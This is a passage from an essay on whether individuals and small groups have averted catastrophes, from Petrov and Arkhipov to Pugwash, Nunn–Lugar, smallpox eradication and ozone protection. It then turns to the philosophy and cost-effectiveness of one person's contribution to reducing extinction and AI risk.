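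Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees with the many people who now call Petrov the man who saved the world. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The alarm went automatically to the air defence forces, the general staff and the national leadership, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. False alarms were fairly common, and there were procedures for checking them. If the leaders had believed the alarm, they would still have first issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order. Podvig thinks they would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

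Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Nobody can now know whether he was right, but any of the three levels of command above Petrov could have rejected the alarm.

The three levels might not have judged independently, though. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and officials on both sides expected the worst. Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack, and the first level had a 10% chance of believing him. If each later level had a 50% chance of believing the report once the level below had accepted it, the chance that all three believed it would be one in forty. It would be one in a thousand if each level had an independent 10% chance. The leaders would still have had to decide to fire. On these invented numbers, Petrov's report removed a serious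 danger, but confirming the attack would probably not have led to war.

Another officer might have made the same report, since any officer could have noticed there were too few missiles. But Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education. Podvig also thinks the report took courage, because the Soviet authorities were very proud of their computerised warning system.

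Vasily Arkhipov had fewer people above him who could have corrected a mistake. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he was aboard B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and Arkhipov alone refused.

The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, gives a messier account. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway with his equipment. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed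 him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

In this account, both the blocked stairway and Arkhipov's calm mattered. But the evidence is thin. The details come from an interview given 50 years later by the captain of another submarine, and none of the crew members who supported the story had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about that night only once, in 1997. He was angry that a journalist had published the story, and he didn't mention his own part in it.

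If Savitsky's order had gone through, others on board might have refused to carry it out, but nobody outside the submarine could have stopped the crew from firing. Savranskaya (2005) found in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that US forces didn't know of the danger. A nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a general war, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid one, but it would have made restraint much harder. Savranskaya also concludes that Soviet commanders may have considered using their nuclear torpedoes more than once. Arkhipov was on only one submarine, so much less famous people must also have shown restraint.

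Experts also disagree about how often individuals have prevented nuclear war. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, believe the world has been lucky and that people who disobeyed the rules have several times "saved the day". Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, looked at 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that none had come very close to nuclear war and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

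If Tertrais is right, most officers in Petrov's place would have been careful too, so the world was safer than it looked and Petrov was easier to replace. If careful officers were rare, Petrov mattered more, and the world's safety depended on who happened to be on duty.

### Scientists who met across the Cold War divide

Unlike Petrov and Arkhipov, who had minutes to act, the scientists of the Pugwash conferences spent years trying to change government policy. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other well-known scientists signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. Two years later, just over twenty people, most of them scientists, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They came from both sides of the Cold War and spoke as private individuals. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, paid for the meeting.

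Supporters often give Pugwash some of the credit for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. Some American scientists thought missile defences would make war more likely. If one side built them, the other could respond by building more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. Defences would also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a system that can stop 100 missiles is little use against 1,000 but may be enough against the 100 that survive a surprise attack.

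The Americans tried to persuade Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and in the private meetings that grew out of it. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, finds strong evidence that they changed some minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings. Before 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss such subjects in person, so these conversations would probably not have happened without Pugwash.

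There is much less evidence that the Soviet scientists then changed their government's policy. They were well connected, some of them to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but hardly any record survives of what they told him. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the main case that they had significant influence. He argues in *Unarmed Forces* that none of the leaders' other reasons for limiting missile defences was decisive.

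Rani is less sure, and thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders still had hopes for missile defence, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in changing their minds. In the other, the leaders' advisers had already decided that the technology wouldn't work, so the leaders lost little by giving up missile defences. They also wanted an agreement with the United States, and would have signed it regardless of what the scientists said.

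The argument could also have reached Moscow without Pugwash. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the ideas behind the treaty to a community of American experts. The US government adopted these ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they spread to the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders would have heard them from American officials anyway. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists, also went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*.

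Even if Pugwash was decisive, the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The number of Soviet warheads kept rising quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a large defensive system. Rani thinks the treaty did more good by improving relations and making later agreements easier. Overall, Pugwash may have had about an even chance of being necessary for a treaty whose benefits were mostly diplomatic. That is still a large achievement for a few dozen scientists who, by one account, were almost always short of money.

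Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, also credit Pugwash with vital background work for other treaties, including the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Here too, signing a treaty did little to reduce the risk. The ban had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

In the 1980s, Soviet scientists advised their government not to copy President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that they recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead. Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly said that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

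Many conservatives instead credit Reagan, whose military spending they believe pushed the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, finds Evangelista's case for the activists powerful, but Abrams was a founding vice-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups the book praises. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that historians struggle to judge Pugwash's influence because its meetings were private and its structure complicated.

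### Two senators and a foundation

The Nunn–Lugar programme had a much clearer route from a few experts to a government decision. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, visited Moscow after the failed coup that August and came back worried about who controlled them. In November he and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending up to $1 billion of the US defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, but had to drop the plan because voters wanted the money spent at home.

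The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had funded research on nuclear dangers for years, and its president, David Hamburg, knew both the researchers and the politicians. A Harvard group that included Ashton Carter had just finished a study of what might happen to the Soviet weapons. On 19 November, Carter, Hamburg and two other experts, William Perry and John Steinbruner, met Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Two days later the senators presented the case to colleagues over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a new plan. The final law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons.

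Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy 155 bombers and 33 submarines that could launch nuclear missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited more than 3,000 strategic warheads between them, and by the end of 1996 they had sent them all to Russia.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty in July 1991 that required large cuts in missiles and bombers. Ukraine gave up its warheads partly in return for security assurances and fuel for its power stations. "Deactivating" a warhead meant taking it off its missile, not destroying it. The programme probably made disarmament faster and safer when Russia could hardly afford it. It may have done the most good by preventing thefts, but nobody can count how many it prevented.

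Nunn was already worried about the Soviet weapons when he met Carter. The researchers' contribution was a detailed case that he could put to other senators within days. Carnegie funded the research before anyone in the Senate needed it, though it could never have paid to secure the Soviet arsenal. In 1993 Perry and Carter moved to the Pentagon, where they helped to run the programme they had argued for.

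### Small offices behind worldwide campaigns

The eradication of smallpox, a natural disease rather than a technological danger, is one of the best examples of a small office achieving something worldwide. In 1966, when smallpox was infecting more than 10 million people a year, the member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved an intensified campaign by a margin of two votes. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the campaign from Geneva with a staff of about ten. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

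Eradication is a weakest-link problem, because one infected country can reinfect the rest. A small central office can therefore be very useful by finding where the campaign is failing and sending help there. The office could also spread good methods. In Nigeria, the doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone, so he found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The method worked so well that the campaign used it in other countries.

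The ten people in Geneva had a lot of help. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. In India, over 100,000 health workers searched house to house for cases. The historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya argues that accounts centred on Geneva give too little credit to national and local staff. Without the central office, richer countries would still have kept smallpox out, and others would probably have got rid of it gradually. But it might have survived for decades in places with wars or weak governments.

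WHO's earlier campaign against malaria began in 1955 with far more money and staff than its smallpox campaign, and it cleared malaria from much of Europe and some other regions. In 1969 WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in the near future. Mosquitoes had become resistant to the main insecticide, and people could carry malaria without obvious symptoms. Smallpox was a much easier target because it caused a visible rash, had no animal host, and had a vaccine that worked with one dose. Since WHO ran both campaigns and the one with the smaller staff succeeded, the difference between the diseases probably mattered more than the quality of either team.

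A few scientists discovered the danger to the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet rays, and helped to reduce it. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. In 1985 three British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. The protocol also created expert panels to review the evidence and possible substitutes. Governments used the panels' findings to tighten the limits, and later agreed to end CFC production.

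Some scholars give most of the credit to the scientists, while others stress that the largest CFC producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The events of March 1988 suggest that evidence mattered even to DuPont. Early that month, its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. A scientific panel organised by NASA then reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, a decision it could make because it had substitutes to sell.

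A team led by NASA scientists later estimated that, without limits on CFC production, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This estimate probably overstates the protocol's effect, because it assumes that production would have grown by 3% a year for decades without any government reacting.

### Having somebody who can act on the advice

In most of these cases, a few well-placed people worked with an institution that could act on what they said. Carter worked with two senators, and the ozone scientists worked with governments willing to negotiate. Well-placed people achieved much less without such an institution. In June 1945, Chicago scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb wrote the Franck report, which warned of a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. They understood the weapon as well as anyone and were right about the arms race.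 But other scientists advising the government saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the government dropped two bombs on Japan that August.

Timing also matters. Rani thinks Pugwash could influence the Soviet government only because its leaders already had other reasons to want a treaty. Nunn's first proposal failed, but his second passed within the same month, after the experts had helped him make a narrower case. The Harvard researchers could not have planned for the coup in Moscow, but they had their study ready when the coup made senators pay attention.

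Seth Baum has compared how much room five risks leave for a few people to make a difference, leaving aside how large each risk is. He thinks nuclear weapons leave the most room for fewer than ten people, because the US president alone can order a launch. Climate change leaves the least, since greenhouse gases come from every country and nearly every industry. He places AI, asteroids and biological risks in between. A small group might find an AI safety method that others readily adopt. In biology, his best example is a harmful one, a laboratory that creates and releases a dangerous pathogen.

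Baum's comparison covers the power to do harm as well as good, and a person can have much more of one than the other. A president could start a nuclear war alone but couldn't end the risk of one, because other countries have nuclear weapons too. The ozone case also shows that a small group can sometimes reduce a problem that looks like climate change. CFCs were emitted all over the world, but a few companies made most of them. A few companies also make most frontier AI, so in this respect it is more like CFCs than carbon dioxide, though these companies have no safer substitute ready to sell.

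### The cases we don't hear about

All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often small groups succeed. Suppose 100 groups each try to change a government policy. Without them, the government would make the change they want in 20 cases. With their help, it does so in 25. Each of those 25 groups can tell a convincing story about its success, but only five changed the outcome. The 75 failures probably left few records, and a historian who studied only the successes might conclude that such groups are very powerful.

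A reader of Rani's study similarly objected that it examined Pugwash because Pugwash seemed to have worked. Rani replied that the study was meant to show the most such meetings can achieve, not what they typically achieve. That is reasonable if most of the benefit comes from a few big successes, but a funder would still need to know how rare those successes are.

Accounts also tend to focus on a hero. In May 2026 a Space Daily headline called Arkhipov "the reason most people alive today exist". A signalling officer stuck on a stairway would be unlikely to get such a headline. Secrecy also hides what people did. The public heard nothing about B-59 for over 30 years, and the political scientist Andrew Bennett expects the list of known close calls to remain incomplete because so many files are still classified. Other people may have prevented disasters without anyone finding out, and those who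 made the opposite choice in a small crisis may be just as unknown.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. It affects some of the cases much more than others.

| Case | What we can observe | What we have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov | a false alarm and no launch | whether Soviet leaders would have believed the alarm |
| Arkhipov | no torpedo fired | whether the crew would have obeyed, and how Kennedy would have responded |
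| Pugwash | a treaty and some changed minds | whether Soviet leaders would have signed anyway |
| Nunn–Lugar | about 7,600 warheads deactivated | how many thefts or sales it prevented |
| Smallpox | from over 10 million cases a year to none | how long the disease would otherwise have lasted |
| Ozone | an almost complete end to CFC production | how soon governments would otherwise have acted |

The last two cases are the strongest evidence that a small group can help reduce a very large danger, because people could measure the harm while it was happening and see it fall. Work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI is more like the first four cases, because a group can't wait for the disaster to begin and then check whether its efforts are helping.

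Historians could reduce the bias by choosing cases before they know how each one ended. The reader who questioned Rani's choice suggested listing every major unofficial dialogue between rival countries, including those that achieved nothing. Researchers could then compare how often governments changed their policies when the groups had access to leaders and when they didn't.

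## Can one person's contribution be large enough to matter?

Historians can judge a person's effect after the fact, but someone deciding whether to spend a career on catastrophic risk has to estimate it in advance. About a thousand people already work on AI safety, so one more seems very unlikely to change whether the world avoids an AI catastrophe. But if all thousand left for that reason, the danger might well grow. Philosophers have argued about this puzzle for decades, mostly using examples unrelated to AI, such as votes, factory smoke and trapped miners.

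### Parfit's miners

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each person with an equal share of what the group achieves.

Suppose a hundred miners will drown unless four people join a rescue. Four have already set out, and you could either join them or go somewhere else and save ten people by yourself. If you joined, your share of the mine rescue would be 100 divided by 5, or 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four will save all the miners without you, so joining them would save no additional miners, and the ten people elsewhere would die.

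The view can also fail in the opposite direction. In another version, which Philosophy Now retells, you are one of only four people who can reach the mine, and a hundred miners will die unless all four go. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Under this view, your share of the mine rescue is only 25 lives, so you should save the fifty, even though the hundred miners will then die.

Parfit proposes looking only at your counterfactual impact instead. The Shapley value would also mislead you in the first rescue, since it credits each of the five people with saving 20 lives.

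### A small chance of a large effect

Parfit's rule seems to make the original puzzle worse, because your counterfactual impact is zero if the outcome is the same with or without you. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that you seldom know the outcome would be the same.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads the farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect is one chicken, exactly as if the butcher ordered them singly. More generally, if $n$ people act, one of them triggers an effect of size $B$, and each is equally likely to be that person, the expected effect of each act is

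$$\frac{1}{n} \times B$$

This is the same as the average effect. On this reasoning, the share-of-the-total view often gives the right number for the wrong reason.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone is equally likely to be the trigger. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) imagines a seller, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. If a customer thought that sales were equally likely to end anywhere in a range of 5,000 around that trigger, buying a shirt would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, or one shirt on average. But the customer knows that sales never come close to the trigger. If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase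 triggers the larger print run is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have the same kind of slack. Shops throw some meat away, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a tiny change in demand doesn't affect how many they raise. Defenders of Kagan answer that sellers set their spare stock according to past sales, so when sales change, the spare stock changes too. This seems right for a shop that adjusts its orders every week, but it doesn't apply to Richard, who prints 20,000 whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000.

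Political measures to reduce catastrophic risk can pass with many more votes than they need. The US Senate approved the plan to secure Soviet weapons by 86 votes to 8, so one more senator's support made no difference to the result. The smallpox campaign passed by two votes, so persuading a single delegation could have decided the outcome. Campaigners can usually tell before a vote whether it is likely to be close.

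In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses cases with slack. If one customer can't help because the trigger is thousands of purchases away, a few hundred customers can't help either, and a theory that implies none of them should bother is right about that case. Only a group big enough to reach the trigger has a reason to act. Someone who can assemble that group may therefore achieve a great deal, but joining a group that is much too small achieves nothing.

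### Helping without making the difference

Some outcomes don't seem to have a trigger. In another of Parfit's examples, ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand other people can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The driver will divide the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man one extra drop. No man would notice one drop, but all the pints together would end the men's thirst.

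Kagan thinks even cases like this contain hidden triggers. He argues that if we added the pints one at a time and kept asking the men how thirsty they were, at some point somebody's answer would have to change. The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that there must be such a point and looks for a reason to give the water that doesn't depend on one.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) argues that an act can make progress towards an outcome without determining whether it happens. Suppose you and many others can each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply a group of thirsty men. On this account, your pint can help as long as it could be part of what relieves their thirst and there is still a real possibility that they will go thirsty for lack of water. If the cart is certain to be full anyway, your pint is superfluous.

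Nefsky also explains why it isn't enough to say that you should "do your part". Pouring in a useless pint doesn't look like doing your part in a rescue. If the point were only to show solidarity, you could hold up a banner instead and keep the water. So to give a good answer, we have to explain how the pint helps the thirsty men.

*What Is the Point of Helping?* takes up the obvious objection to Nefsky's own answer, that it is hard to see what the help is worth if the men will feel exactly the same either way. A further difficulty in choosing a career is that many jobs would help, and knowing this doesn't show which would help most.

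Work on extinction risk is less like the drops of water than it first appears, because humanity either survives or doesn't, whereas a man may not feel any different when he is slightly less thirsty. A person who lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million has a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Kagan's method can handle this, provided we don't assume that the chance equals the average.

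### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people together cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point over their whole careers. The average share is 0.01 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Expected lives saved are the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them, so with eight billion people alive, each contributor saves an average of 80,000 expected lives.

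The thousandth person probably adds less than the average, because earlier arrivals took the best opportunities. Suppose the risk reduction from $N$ people is

$$R(N) = 1\% \times \frac{\ln(1 + N/100)}{\ln 11}$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and dividing by $\ln 11$ makes the total one percentage point when $N$ is 1,000. The first person saves about 330,000 expected lives and the hundredth about 167,000. The thousandth saves about 30,000, which is 38% of the average, and a five-thousandth would save about 6,500. If people were useful only in combination, like the paired inspectors, the thousandth could add more than the average.

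Even 30,000 lives is far more than a doctor could hope to save. But the figure depends on several generous assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected lives saved by the thousandth person |
|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| Others do less in response, which cancels half of the benefit | 15,000 |
| The work has a 30% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it | 12,000 |
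| All 1,000 people together cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points | 300 |
| All three changes | 60 |

For comparison, GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, someone who gave $10,000 a year for 40 years would save 80 lives, more than the 60 for the person in the last row. The 60 would fall further if someone else would otherwise have done some of the same work. If the chance of doing harm rose above 50%, the expected effect would be negative, and a more talented or hard-working person would do more damage.

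The total matters most in this table and is the hardest number to defend. Nobody has shown that AI safety research has cut the risk by one percentage point, or even by a hundredth of one. The other changes are easier to investigate, since a researcher can at least ask whether a company would have paid for the same work or whether the results might speed up a dangerous technology.

### Published estimates

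*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a calculator for individual careers. Its main input is the share of the risk that disappears each time total research doubles. The default is 5%, and the author found little to base it on except a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%. A field of about 1,100 researchers might reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending mostly on this input.

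If a newcomer adds one part in 1,100 to the total research, the 5% default means that they remove roughly one part in 15,000 of whatever risk there is. If that risk is 3%, the average answer from AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the newcomer saves about 16,000 expected lives. If it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, they save about 2,000. Both results fall within the range of the invented example, but this is weak support because the 5% is close to invented too.

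In the calculator, a career also ends when AI can do the work. On one forecast, a student graduating in May 2029 would have only 3.6 working years. A commenter pointed out that the forecasting group named as the source had probably never made that forecast, and that several websites had repeated the error. In another exchange in the comments, about the chance that safety work does harm, one participant thought nobody should enter the field without a theory of how earlier safety work had backfired and a plan for avoiding the same mistake. The participant considered this more important than adjusting the calculator.

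Estimates of what money can achieve vary even more. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) discusses two of the best known. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological causes. They estimated that risk in three ways, which led to costs from 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life saved.

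Both estimates are low because they count people who have not been born yet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a population of ten billion for the next million years. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and use the highest of the paper's three risk estimates (0.5% to 2% per century), the same programme costs roughly $160,000 to $630,000 per life, even if the catastrophe would have come soon enough to kill all of them. That is at least 30 times the price of saving a life with bed nets.

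Spending to reduce the risk might still be a bargain for a rich government. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, in line with what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most versions of Jones's model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that would be around $300 billion a year, over 150 times what charitable funders were likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

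This conclusion depends on how much risk reduction a dollar buys, which a reader asked about in a discussion of Jones's paper under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). There is no measurement of this, so Jones tries a range of assumptions. The large figure is therefore better evidence that the problem deserves money than that any particular grant will help.

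A small misunderstanding about inputs can also change the answer a hundredfold. Readers of one estimate for improving powerful institutions at first took it to mean that $1 billion would cut extinction risk by one percentage point. One of them then noticed that the plan seemed to involve ten institutions and a century of spending, so the same reduction would cost $100 billion. Counting only people alive today, this raises the cost per life saved from $12.50 to $1,250.

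Better methods are hard to find. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists ways to estimate cost-effectiveness and marks randomised trials as impossible and Shapley values as "even more impossible". It recommends estimating intermediate results instead, such as the number of useful papers or trained researchers, though how much these reduce the risk is still a guess.

Estimates for AI also go out of date sooner than those for global health because the field changes much faster, as the grantmaker Claire Zabel explained in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*. Manifund had helped produce an estimate covering people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but by April 2026 it was not preparing any others.

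### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad argues that the largest estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk come from bad models of the future. He first criticises Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if the Earth could support $10^{16}$ more lives over the next billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, a hundred million lives.

A millionth of a percentage point sounds tiny, but Bostrom means the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is $r$, the chance of surviving them all is

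$$(1 - r)^{10{,}000{,}000}$$

For humanity to have even a millionth of 1% chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk of extinction per century, $r$, has to stay below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Nobody alive today is likely to bring the risk down to two in a million and keep it there for that long.

We can hope to make our own century safer, but the value of doing so depends on how dangerous later centuries are. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete only about four more centuries after surviving this one, not the million years in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation. Thorstad recalculated their costs, assuming that total risk stays at 20% per century and that the programme makes only this century safer.

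| Assumed chance of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life | Thorstad's revised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions they are more cost-effective than the programme in every row. If the total risk were 1% per century instead of 20%, the revised costs would be 20 times lower, and the programme might be more cost-effective in the first row. In this model, a high risk in later centuries makes surviving the present one less valuable, even though pessimism about humanity's prospects usually makes people keener to prevent extinction.

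Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be so large. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, and in many countries the figure is well below two. The demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settled at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Bostrom's "conservative" figure is more than 300,000 times as large.

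One reader objected that these aren't mistakes in moral mathematics like the ones Parfit identified, because the arithmetic is sound and the dispute is about facts. That seems fair, and the facts are very uncertain. Some philosophers believe we are living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are right, and that if they are, humanity will last another 10,000 centuries. That possibility alone adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, far more than the four expected if the risk stays at 20% per century.

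Thorstad's corrections show that most of the distant future's value in these calculations can come from one optimistic scenario, though they don't settle how valuable that future is. They hardly affect the 30,000 lives in the worked example or Jones's case for public spending, since both leave out future people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can ignore the dispute, but leaving out future people makes the cost per life much higher.

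### Acting on tiny chances

Even a correct calculation can recommend something that seems foolish. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. Giving it to a health charity would very probably do some modest good. Giving it to work on preventing extinction would almost certainly achieve nothing, but has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving humanity. If the future is valuable enough, the donation to extinction work has the higher expected value.

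Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh any ordinary good. Some propose avoiding it by ignoring chances below a certain size. Such chances are also unreliable guides in practice, because nobody can tell a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving the world from an equal chance of destroying it, so we may be wrong even about whether an action's expected effect is good or bad.

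The chances in the worked example are much larger. The thousandth person has about a 1 in 264,000 chance of preventing extinction, roughly the chance of tossing 18 heads in a row. Engineers and doctors take risks of this size seriously when many lives are at stake. With all three pessimistic changes, the net reduction in risk is closer to 1 in 130 million, and it is harder to tell whether the estimate is meaningful.

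Parfit considered ignoring small chances one of the mistakes in moral mathematics (Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*). One problem is that a group can lose a large benefit if every member ignores a small one. If each of the 1,000 people in the example ignored any chance below 1 in 20,000, all of them would stay at home, even though together they could have cut the risk by a percentage point.

The answer can also depend on whether we assess a whole career or each year of it. A 1 in 264,000 chance spread over 40 years is about 1 in 10 million per year. Someone who ignored any chance below one in a million would judge the whole career worthwhile but no single year of it. Greaves and colleagues add that the tiny number in Evie's case is the chance that *she* makes the difference. The chance of extinction itself may be quite large, so a rule for ignoring tiny chances gives no reason to ignore it.

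None of this shows that Evie should give her money to extinction work. A career with a 1 in 264,000 chance of preventing extinction is easy to defend without settling how to treat a chance of one in a trillion trillion. The argument for a particular job is much stronger if it still holds when we count only people alive today and leave out the most extreme possibilities.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

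Greaves and colleagues show that wanting to make a difference yourself, as many people do, can conflict with wanting the world to go better. People often assume the two are the same. In the paper's simplest example, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would be the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves a life.

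Few people would defend Jacinta, but a similar motive is harder to notice when results are uncertain. Someone may avoid a long-shot research project because it will probably fail and they would feel they had wasted their life. This person is averse to risk in the difference they make. Someone averse to risk for the world, who mainly feared bad outcomes for it, might be especially keen to work on preventing catastrophe, even if their own work was unlikely to matter.

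Greaves and colleagues show that caution about one's own impact can conflict with wanting a better world. Their example is a coin toss, with numbers that measure how good the world will be under each outcome.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

With either option, the world has an even chance of ending up at 10. Otherwise it reaches 20 with A and 21 with B, so B is better for the world. But A always improves things by 10, whereas B makes no difference if the coin lands heads and improves things by 21 if it lands tails. A person who wants to be sure of having helped may therefore choose A.

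The harm can be greater when many people choose like this. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small amount of harm, or take a harmless gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both gamble, they are certain to save four lives in total without causing harm. If each wants to be sure of saving someone, both take the safe option, and they still save four lives in total but also cause harm.

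In a large research field the loss could be much bigger. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to make AI safe, of which exactly one will work, and finding it would save 10,000 lives. Each of 1,000 researchers can either test a different one or take a job that saves five lives for certain. If they all take the job, they save 5,000 lives. If they all do the research, 999 of them will find nothing, but together they will save 10,000 lives.

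Real projects aren't linked this closely. If each one had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000 lives, there would be a 37% chance that they all failed. The research would still save twice as many lives on average, but a cautious group could reasonably prefer the safe jobs. The argument is strongest when people try different solutions to the same problem, because one person's failure then makes another's success more likely.

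Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is wrong to want to make a difference personally. Doing so may make a life more meaningful, and people can have good reasons for action besides doing the most good. They also note that the conflict between Rio and Renzo disappears if both care about the difference they make together. An employer can encourage this by choosing a varied set of long shots and offering researchers the same security whether or not their project succeeds.
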